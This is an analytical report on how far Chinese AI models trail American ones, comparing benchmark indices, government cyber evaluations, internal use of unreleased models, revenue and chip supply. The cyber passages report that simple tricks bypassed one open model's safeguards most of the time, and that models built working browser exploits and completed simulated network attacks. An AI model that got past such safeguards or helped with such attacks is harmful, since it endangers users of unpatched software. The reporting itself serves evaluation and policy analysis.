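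The scores on individual tests show how DeepSeek and CAISI could reach such different conclusions. The table gives the scores for seven of the nine tests. The other two are mathematics tests on which all the models scored at least 92 percent.

| Percentage score in CAISI's evaluation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
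| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |

V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of the nine tests, and ahead on four of those six. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which DeepSeek's report did not include. Someone who saw only the first six could reasonably think V4 Pro had caught up with Opus 4.6.

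Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which is an obvious objection to relying on it. CAISI built the benchmark, keeps the tasks private and has published only a short description. CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China, so outsiders have reason to want more than its word. If it published the tasks, people could check them, but developers could also train on them.

CAISI has a partial reply. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, supplies the ARC-AGI-2 questions. V4 Pro was also well behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges come from a hacking platform at Arizona State University, though CAISI estimated that score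 from a sample of the tasks.

These points answer the suspicion that CAISI chose its tests to fit a conclusion or ran the model badly, but they don't show that eight months is the right figure for every purpose. CAISI decided which fields to include and weighted them equally, and a customer who cares mostly about science would weight science more heavily.

The results also don't show that DeepSeek trained its model to pass public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scores 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, close to V4 Pro's 74 and 44. PortBench may separate the strongest models from the rest better than the public tests do. In that case, V4 Pro earned its public scores fairly, but those tests could not measure how far behind it was.

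The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately tested V4 Pro on hacking. Its July report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported that on short tasks V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4 Pro. In a simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4 Pro and had not been at the frontier in hacking. These results cover only hacking, but they are closer to CAISI's estimate than to DeepSeek's.

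A similar disagreement followed in June over GLM-5.2. Z.ai put its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as matching models like Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and rated it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

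### A weak field behind a strong average

Two models can have equal or nearly equal average scores even if one is far behind in a field that matters. Suppose they score the same on eight tests and one model is 44 points behind on the ninth. If all nine tests count equally, that model's average is about five points lower. If the index leaves out the ninth test, the two averages are equal.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a weakness of about that size in July 2026. The day after its announcement, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding votes. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored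 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

The difference was larger for the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 managed this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. In the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

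Even within hacking, a model can catch up on one skill and still be well behind on another. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8. GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test of building attacks, against 247.

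Estimates for cybersecurity as a whole agree fairly well, and none of them is close to zero:

| Open-weight models tested | Source | How far behind in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) bases its estimate on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, an earlier study by Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind, based on how long a task would take a human expert.

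Epoch AI's figure may not reflect a special weakness in hacking, since its overall average lag for January to May was four or six months, depending on how catching up is defined. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking (about four months) than overall (about six).

In July, UK AISI warned that its estimate might not last. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, and nobody knew how quickly open-weight models would match them. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

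The same Kimi K3.1 Pro had looked much closer to the frontier on a general index. On 24 October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. A day earlier, Mantell and Stewart had listed GPT-6 Astra as joint leader on the ECI. Anyone relying on the Artificial Analysis index alone could have concluded that a Chinese model had overtaken one of the two best in the world. Three days later, the new version of that index put Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the leader.

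### When equal scores are enough

A dangerous ability may matter just as much after the leader has built a better model. If attackers have a model that can break into a computer network, that network is at risk even if a better model exists elsewhere. UK AISI therefore treats the gap as time to prepare. While only closed models have an ability, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards.

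Anthropic used its lead in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that this advantage had largely gone by 29 September. GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks on its own, and simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

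Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous. But in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Mythos 5's large lead on ExploitBench made no difference to users still waiting for those fixes.

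An attacker may not need a model that matches the best ones. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. If its true chance is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, an average score understates what a model can do for someone who can fail and try again.

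Customers, too, can care more about a fixed standard than about the frontier. If two models both do a job reliably, the cheaper one is usually the better buy. UK AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

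Some tests that give a misleading picture of the lead are therefore useful to buyers. A saturated mathematics test is a poor guide to which country is ahead, but its scores are what a tutoring company needs if its pupils bring problems of that difficulty. Arena's votes are good evidence for a company that wants a chatbot people like. A company that wants its old software rewritten in a new language should look at a test like PortBench, on which GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2.

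## What changes when ten models are counted instead of the best one?

The gap between two countries' best models depends on only those two models. Broader measures also count the models behind them. Three of these measures are easy to confuse: the average score of each side's ten best models, each side's share of the world's top ten places, and the number of developers within a given distance of the frontier.

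### A worked example

Suppose side A has one model that scores 160 and nine that score 150, while side B has ten that score 154. Each model comes from a different developer.

A's best model scores 6 points higher than B's, but A's ten-model average is 3 points lower, at (160 + 9 × 150) / 10 = 151 compared with B's 154. In a joint ranking, A has the top model and B has the next nine.

The number of developers near the frontier depends on what counts as near. Only A's leader is within 5 points of 160. Eleven developers, ten of them B's, are within 6 points, and all twenty are within 10.

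The best-model gap shows which tasks are possible only in A, such as one that needs a score of 160. The average shows that A's other models score well below its best. If the developer of that model closed, A's best score would be 150 and B would be 4 points ahead. The share of places doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. B would take the same nine places whether its models all scored 151 or all scored 159.

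Counting several versions of one model distorts the average. Developers often sell a model at several settings, which control how long it works on an answer, and some rankings list each setting separately. Suppose A's best model appears five times, with scores of 160, 159, 158, 157 and 156. The four extra entries push four of A's weaker models out of its ten best and raise A's average from 151 to 154. A now ties with B, although it has built no new model, and holds five of the top ten places instead of one.

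The number of Chinese models in a top ten can depend on whether the ranking lists each model once or several times. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the Artificial Analysis top ten from 31 May 2026, lists GPT-5.5 three times and Gemini 3.5 Flash twice, and two of its ten entries are Chinese. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy from a week later, lists each model once, and three of its top ten are Chinese. The count would probably have been four if the later top ten had included Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was tenth on the earlier list.

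### Ten American models against ten Chinese ones

Epoch AI publishes the ECI score of each model, so anyone can work out a top-ten average. These were the leading models in mid-June 2026, with each model counted once whatever its settings:

| Rank within country | United States | ECI | China | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
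| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 |
| 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 150.1 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 149.8 |
| 7 | GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 |
| 8 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.4 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 147.0 |
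| Average | | 157.6 | | 150.2 |

The United States led by 8.1 points on the best model and by 7.4 on the ten-model average, so the two measures nearly agree. The last few models don't affect the average much. Replacing the tenth Chinese model with one that scored 150 would raise China's average by only 0.3 points.

No Chinese model was in the world's top ten on the ECI, where at least 16 American models scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. At about the same time, two or three of the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index were Chinese. China's share of the top ten therefore depended on the index as well as on how the list treated model versions.

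Of the ten American models, five came from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and one from Google. Counting only each developer's best model removes this repetition and shrinks the gap to about 6 points. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 158.0, and those from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek averaged 151.8. The gap is smaller because Google and Meta were well behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

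### Two percentages that compare only the best models

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes what sounds like a broad measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives the gap as 10 to 15 percent on average over the previous 12 months, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily reported that it was about 3 percent by early October.

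The October figure matches a comparison of one Chinese model with one American model. It uses LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The 2.3-point difference is 2.8 percent of Anthropic's score, which rounds to 3.

China looks further behind in the same ranking when more places are counted. DeepSeek's model was sixth, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese. In June, when the gap was 6 percent, Chinese models held two places. If the June count also covered the top 15, the gap between the best models halved while China gained only one place.

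A gap of 3 percent also looks larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 of 100 possible points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 percent more.

Even when only one model from each side is compared, the choice of metric can make the gap several times larger or smaller. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, tracked each side's best score on three metrics, using data on 447 models up to 20 March 2026. The American lead ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric.

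SPAR also found that developers' own benchmark scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. If both sides overstate their scores equally, the gap between them does not change. But comparing one side's own figures with independent tests of the other could easily create or hide a lead of this size.

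### Weeks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

First place changes often if every new model counts. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days from March 2023, according to Epoch AI. By June 2026, another 17 models had led, for a median of about seven weeks, and none had led for 100 days.

The leading model changed three times in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI was the leading company throughout. GPT-5.3 Codex took first place in February, GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. If unreleased models counted, Anthropic would probably have led for 16 days in April with Claude Mythos Preview, whose score one estimate put at 161.

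Epoch AI's scores and release dates also show how far OpenAI's two main American rivals trailed it. The gaps below use Raschka's method, which counts from OpenAI's first model with an equal or higher score.

| Rival's new best model in 2026 | ECI | Weeks behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 155.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | 155.1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) | 156.3 | 6 |
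| Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) | 158.3 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 161.0 | 7 |

Anthropic was never more than seven weeks behind on the day of a release. The order of the two companies is also uncertain, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were 0.3 points apart and the uncertainty interval for each spans more than ten points.

Google was two weeks behind in February, but it had not released a higher-scoring model by 16 June, and the gap had grown to 19 weeks. Alibaba, the leading Chinese developer, was 27 weeks behind OpenAI on that date. Google, the third American company, was therefore closer to Alibaba than to OpenAI, in weeks as well as in points.

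All three American companies led the Artificial Analysis index at some point in the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first in January, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The scores for 30 April come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The index changed during the year, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

| Best score on the Artificial Analysis index | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
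|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| 31 May 2026 | 60 | 61 | 57 |
| 27 October 2026 | 57 | 58 | 50 |

Anthropic took first place from OpenAI in Artificial Analysis's ranking in May. The two companies tied at 53 on 7 September, after Artificial Analysis had revised its scoring three times in less than a week, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Anthropic was ahead again on 27 October, with Google 8 points behind. The next day Artificial Analysis ranked a new Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first.

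Google can't have gained 8 points of ability overnight, so it must have had a model close to that level before 28 October. The gap measured the day before therefore partly reflected Google's release schedule. A company that judges its rivals by their public models can be wrong about who is close behind.

### Who would lead if the leader stopped?

Broader measures are most useful for working out who would lead if the front-runner stopped. Suppose OpenAI had stopped developing models in mid-June 2026. Anthropic was 0.3 points behind, so the American lead over China would have fallen only from 8.1 points to 7.8. If Anthropic had stopped as well, Google would have been in front with 155.1, just 1.9 points ahead of Alibaba, which is too small a difference to be sure of the order. Two companies therefore accounted for 6.2 of the 8.1 points, which can't be seen by comparing only the best model from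 each country.

China's top score would have dropped by 1.8 points without its two best developers, Alibaba and Z.ai, while the United States' would have dropped by 6.2 without OpenAI and Anthropic. This supports Gul's argument that China's AI industry has "no single point of failure", because other companies would keep the country near the frontier if one or two failed. But the United States would still have had the higher score.

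Whether the dozens of Chinese developers in Gul's account count as rivals for first place depends on how far behind the frontier a rival can be. In mid-June, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers within 5 ECI points of the frontier, or about three months at its recent pace. Google and Meta were within 7 points. At least seven developers, including Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, were within 10 points, or about six months.

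A developer that is behind overall can still lead in one field. Gul thinks China may overtake the United States this way, with different companies leading in different fields. ByteDance's Seedance, for example, is one of the strongest video generators. The October results from Artificial Analysis show some sign of this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models overall, but Google, Meta and Moonshot each had the best score on one of the nine tests.

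These counts show who is close enough to take over, but not how fast the followers would progress without a leader. A company that trains its models partly on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation, might slow down if the rival stopped.

The number of rivals can also fall. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, expects that China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030, 凤凰网 reports. The Chinese market has more than 1,100 large language models, and Lea thinks the industry must consolidate to become profitable. If it consolidates, some of the companies now close enough to take over may be gone in a few years.

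## What do deployment and computing power show that rankings miss?

A ranking compares released models. It leaves out unreleased ones, how much people use each model, and how many chips each side has to build and run the next one. Companies and countries sometimes rank in a different order on these measures.

### Use inside the developer

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 governance report, calls a company's use of its own AI systems internal deployment. This use can begin long before a model appears in any ranking. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but gave access only to selected partners. The public got a model of about the same level on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 came out.

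Anthropic's staff were therefore up to 15 weeks ahead of the public. The lead may have been shorter, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April. Fifteen weeks (105 days) is slightly longer than the 93 days by which Raschka found open-weight models trailing closed ones in December.

A head start like this matters more if the model helps to build its successor. Suppose a private model lets its developer do research *k* times as fast as it could with the models its rivals have. In *m* months the developer makes *k·m* months of progress, so it gains (*k* − 1)·*m* months on its rivals. In 42 days of private use, it gains an extra 21 days if *k* is 1.5, or an extra 42 if *k* is 2. The gains compound if the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research even more.

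Anthropic has published some evidence on the size of *k*. In March 2026, while Mythos Preview was still internal, the company polled 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, and that the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

There are two reasons to think *k* was far below four. First, the poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI, but rivals had their own models and could buy Claude Opus 4.6. Second, output is different from progress. Anthropic's safety report, published with the model, says that doubling everyone's output would make progress much less than twice as fast, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not compress two years of progress into one. If that is right, *k* was below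 2, and Anthropic gained less than 42 additional days from the 42 days.

Anthropic was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and based it mainly on a judgement that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

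The model was much better at some parts of research than others. Anthropic reports that, in a test, the model made the code that trains a small AI model about 52 times as fast on average, compared with about three times for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, so those decisions could slow research however fast the experiments ran.

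Anthropic nevertheless expects internal use to decide the competition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's stock-market filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### Why outsiders can't measure the internal lead

Measuring a lead requires the same information from both sides, so one company's disclosure is not enough. In early March 2026, OpenAI had the highest public score on the ECI, but Anthropic's staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview, whose estimated score was higher. Only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about level with that estimate. OpenAI's staff must have had some version of it before the release, so either company could have been ahead in March.

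This is why scaling01 counted the forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview from its announcement rather than from February, when Anthropic had the model internally. Comparing Anthropic's internal date with Moonshot's public one would have added 42 days to the gap, even if Moonshot's staff also had their own model weeks before anyone else.

Information about more recent models is vaguer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with both companies who described unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it can't be converted into months of lead over a rival whose unreleased models are also unknown.

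The hidden part of the lead may grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) points out that the same delay hides more capability when progress is faster. At the frontier's recent pace of about 1.6 ECI points a month, a three-month delay hides about five points, and at twice that pace it would hide about ten.

Patel also expects the delays to get longer. A public release requires safeguards, legal work and arrangements with cloud companies, which take time that a developer could spend on its next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argued in 2025 that competition might lead companies to release less. If the leader stopped releasing models, for that reason or because it thought them unsafe, public rankings would show the follower catching up even if the real lead was growing.

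Two proposals would change what outsiders can see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, but they could measure a lead only if Anthropic's rivals let them in too. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days, which would let outsiders test every model used for AI research.

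The waiting period would also shrink the advantage of private use. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. If a 14-day wait had begun on 24 February, Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview for AI research on 28 of the 42 days before the announcement, and a 60-day wait would have ruled out all 42.

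### Use by customers, developers and factories

Revenue shows what people will pay for. Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier (Kitson, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, 2026). By 31 October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to a company filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

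American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, partly because they charge for them. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that most top American models are available only for payment, while many top Chinese models are free to download (Chan, 2026). A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers adds nothing to the maker's revenue, however much it uses the model.

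A leader can also keep its revenue after followers have learned to do much of the same work. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, which they put at more than $65 billion a year. Two months later, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. Revenue alone doesn't show whether customers found the remaining difference in quality worth paying for or were just slow to switch.

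Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and that developers were also building more new models on Chinese ones. Airbnb's customer service agent, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because someone may download a model and never run it, or a company may download it once and serve a million customers.

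The number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is closer to a measure of work done. Public figures cover only part of the market. One source is OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. According to Digital Applied, a digital agency, models from the Chinese company Xiaomi handled 21.1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in April 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro ranked first in use but tenth in measured intelligence.

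The reversal on OpenRouter is real, but it is weak evidence of use worldwide. Customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in the figures, and developers who choose a service with many models may care more than others about price. A cheap model can also attract a lot of simple work. Counts of users, by contrast, understate heavy use, because someone who asks one question a week counts as much as an engineer who keeps ten agents busy all day.

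China's largest measured advantage is in factories. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Stanford HAI figures showing that China installed more than 295,000 industrial robots in a year and the United States installed 34,200. That is nearly nine times as many, but China has about four times as many people, so it installed about twice as many per person. Many industrial robots also repeat fixed movements and use nothing like a frontier model. The figures are better evidence of China's capacity to put AI into factories than of how much AI is already there.

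Physical uses of AI don't all favour China. Chan notes that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but describes two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, as the leaders in self-driving cars.

### Ding's argument that spread matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, mainly by spreading it through its economy. That is a reason to care about these figures even if they show little about who has the best model.

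The argument is that such technologies raise productivity slowly. A factory owner who replaces a steam engine with an electric motor gains little at first. The large gains come when the whole factory is laid out around electric motors and thousands of other factories have done the same, which takes decades. Inventors can't keep most of these gains, because other countries can buy or copy the technology. The country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers, training colleges and links between researchers and firms to use it everywhere.

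Ding contrasts this with the view that power goes to whichever country dominates the newest industries. Around 1900, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and its large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American firms spread computers through more of their economy.

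Chinese policy is partly in line with this argument. Chan describes a national programme, "AI Plus", for bringing AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government, and says that Chinese policymakers care more about such uses than about building artificial general intelligence. But in a 2023 article, Ding found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that measures of innovation therefore exaggerated its rise.

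OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the firms furthest along with AI are increasing their lead over others with access to the same models, because they give agents more complex work, along with the context and tools to finish it. OpenAI sells the products it describes, so it has an interest in urging firms to use them more. Still, a gap between firms with the same models can't come from a lead in models, and it is what we would expect if Ding's argument is right.

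The main reply is that AI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies such as the electric motor, may help to invent its own successors. If AI does much of AI research, a developer can extend a short lead inside its own laboratory, without waiting for factories and hospitals to reorganise.

A lead grows only if the leader's extra speed outweighs what followers gain by copying. Suppose the leader makes *k* months of progress for every month of progress a follower makes on its own, and the follower gains another *c* months by learning from the leader. The lead then grows by *k* − 1 − *c* months every month. With *k* at 1.3 and *c* at 0.2, a six-month lead becomes 7.2 months after a year. With *c* at 0.4, it shrinks to 4.8 months. The lead compounds only if getting further ahead also raises *k*.

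Evidence from public models favours Ding's argument, since the gaps between them have mostly stayed at a few months instead of growing steadily. Patel adds that labour market data do not yet show AI automating any white-collar job from start to finish, which fits a slow spread. But public models are a weak test of whether a research lead compounds, because a compounding lead would appear first inside the developers. Ding's argument is also about how countries become richer and stronger over decades, while a compounding research lead could matter within a year or two.

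Deployment and research also support each other. Revenue from customers pays for chips, and a country that can quickly build robots, power stations and data centres has an advantage if shortages of these start to limit AI research.

### How large is the gap in computing power?

Developers use chips to train models, run experiments, and run finished models for customers or their own staff. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It bases the conversion on each chip's maximum speed for one kind of calculation and warns that chips have other strengths and weaknesses.

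By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Even if Chinese companies had owned the remaining 29 percent, the five American companies would still have had 2.4 times as much.

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends on which chips count as Chinese. Epoch AI counts chips sold to companies based in China. It leaves out smuggled chips and counts chips that Chinese developers rent from American owners as American. Sullivan gives a figure of four percent without smuggling and remote access, and 40 percent with them. If both are percentages of the same American total, the United States has either 25 or 2.5 times as much computing power as China. Wang's estimate of about seven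 times falls between the two.

American export controls are the main reason Chinese developers have to go to such trouble. In October 2022 and 2023, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia and AMD then designed weaker chips that the rules allowed, such as Nvidia's H20. According to Chan, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent.

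China's production of AI chips was still small by world standards. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. Even if all these chips matched the H100, they would equal only about 6 percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

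Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the long term, because they gave the government and its companies a reason to build a supply chain without American parts. If so, the controls could widen the gap in computing power now and narrow it later.

Spending points to a large American advantage in the near future. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Rogelberg reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure probably understates China's resources, since Alibaba alone planned to spend more than that each year.

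### Why computing power does not measure the present lead

A company with more chips can have fewer left for research. Suppose one developer has ten units of computing power and needs seven to serve its customers, while another has five and needs one. The first has three units left for research and the second has four. But revenue from customers pays for later chips. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has signed commitments worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure.

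Chip ownership is an even rougher guide. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, can't use many of the chips Google owns, because Google rents them to other firms or needs them for products such as search. Outsiders can estimate the total computing power a laboratory uses, but it is harder to tell how much of it goes to research.

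New chips also take time to produce a better model. The models in today's rankings were built with chips used months ago, and today's chips will contribute to models that don't exist yet. The results also depend on the developer's methods. Computing power is therefore not a direct measure of the present lead, and a sevenfold advantage can exist alongside a gap of a few months. Chan attributes the narrow gap to more efficient Chinese models, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation.

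Computing power still helps predict future leads, because a developer with more of it can try more ideas and train larger models. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese developers from evading export controls and distilling American models. The forecast comes from a company that competes with those developers. It also depends on both policies working, so it doesn't show how much of the lead would come from chips alone.

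Computing power is part of the present lead in that, as scaling01 points out, it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once and how fast they work. If two countries had equally good models that needed the same computing power for each task, a country with seven times the other's computing power could run seven times as many copies. If the other country's model needed only a third as much computing power for each task, the advantage would fall to about 2.3 times. The advantage matters most if the copies are doing AI research, because adding chips is then like adding researchers.

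### Which changes of order do the data support?

The best-supported reversal between countries is in open models. The United States had the best model overall and far more computing power, but China led in downloads of open-weight models. China also installed many more industrial robots. Neither finding shows that China uses more AI overall, because the download figures exclude paid use and the robot figures exclude AI use in offices, laboratories and homes.

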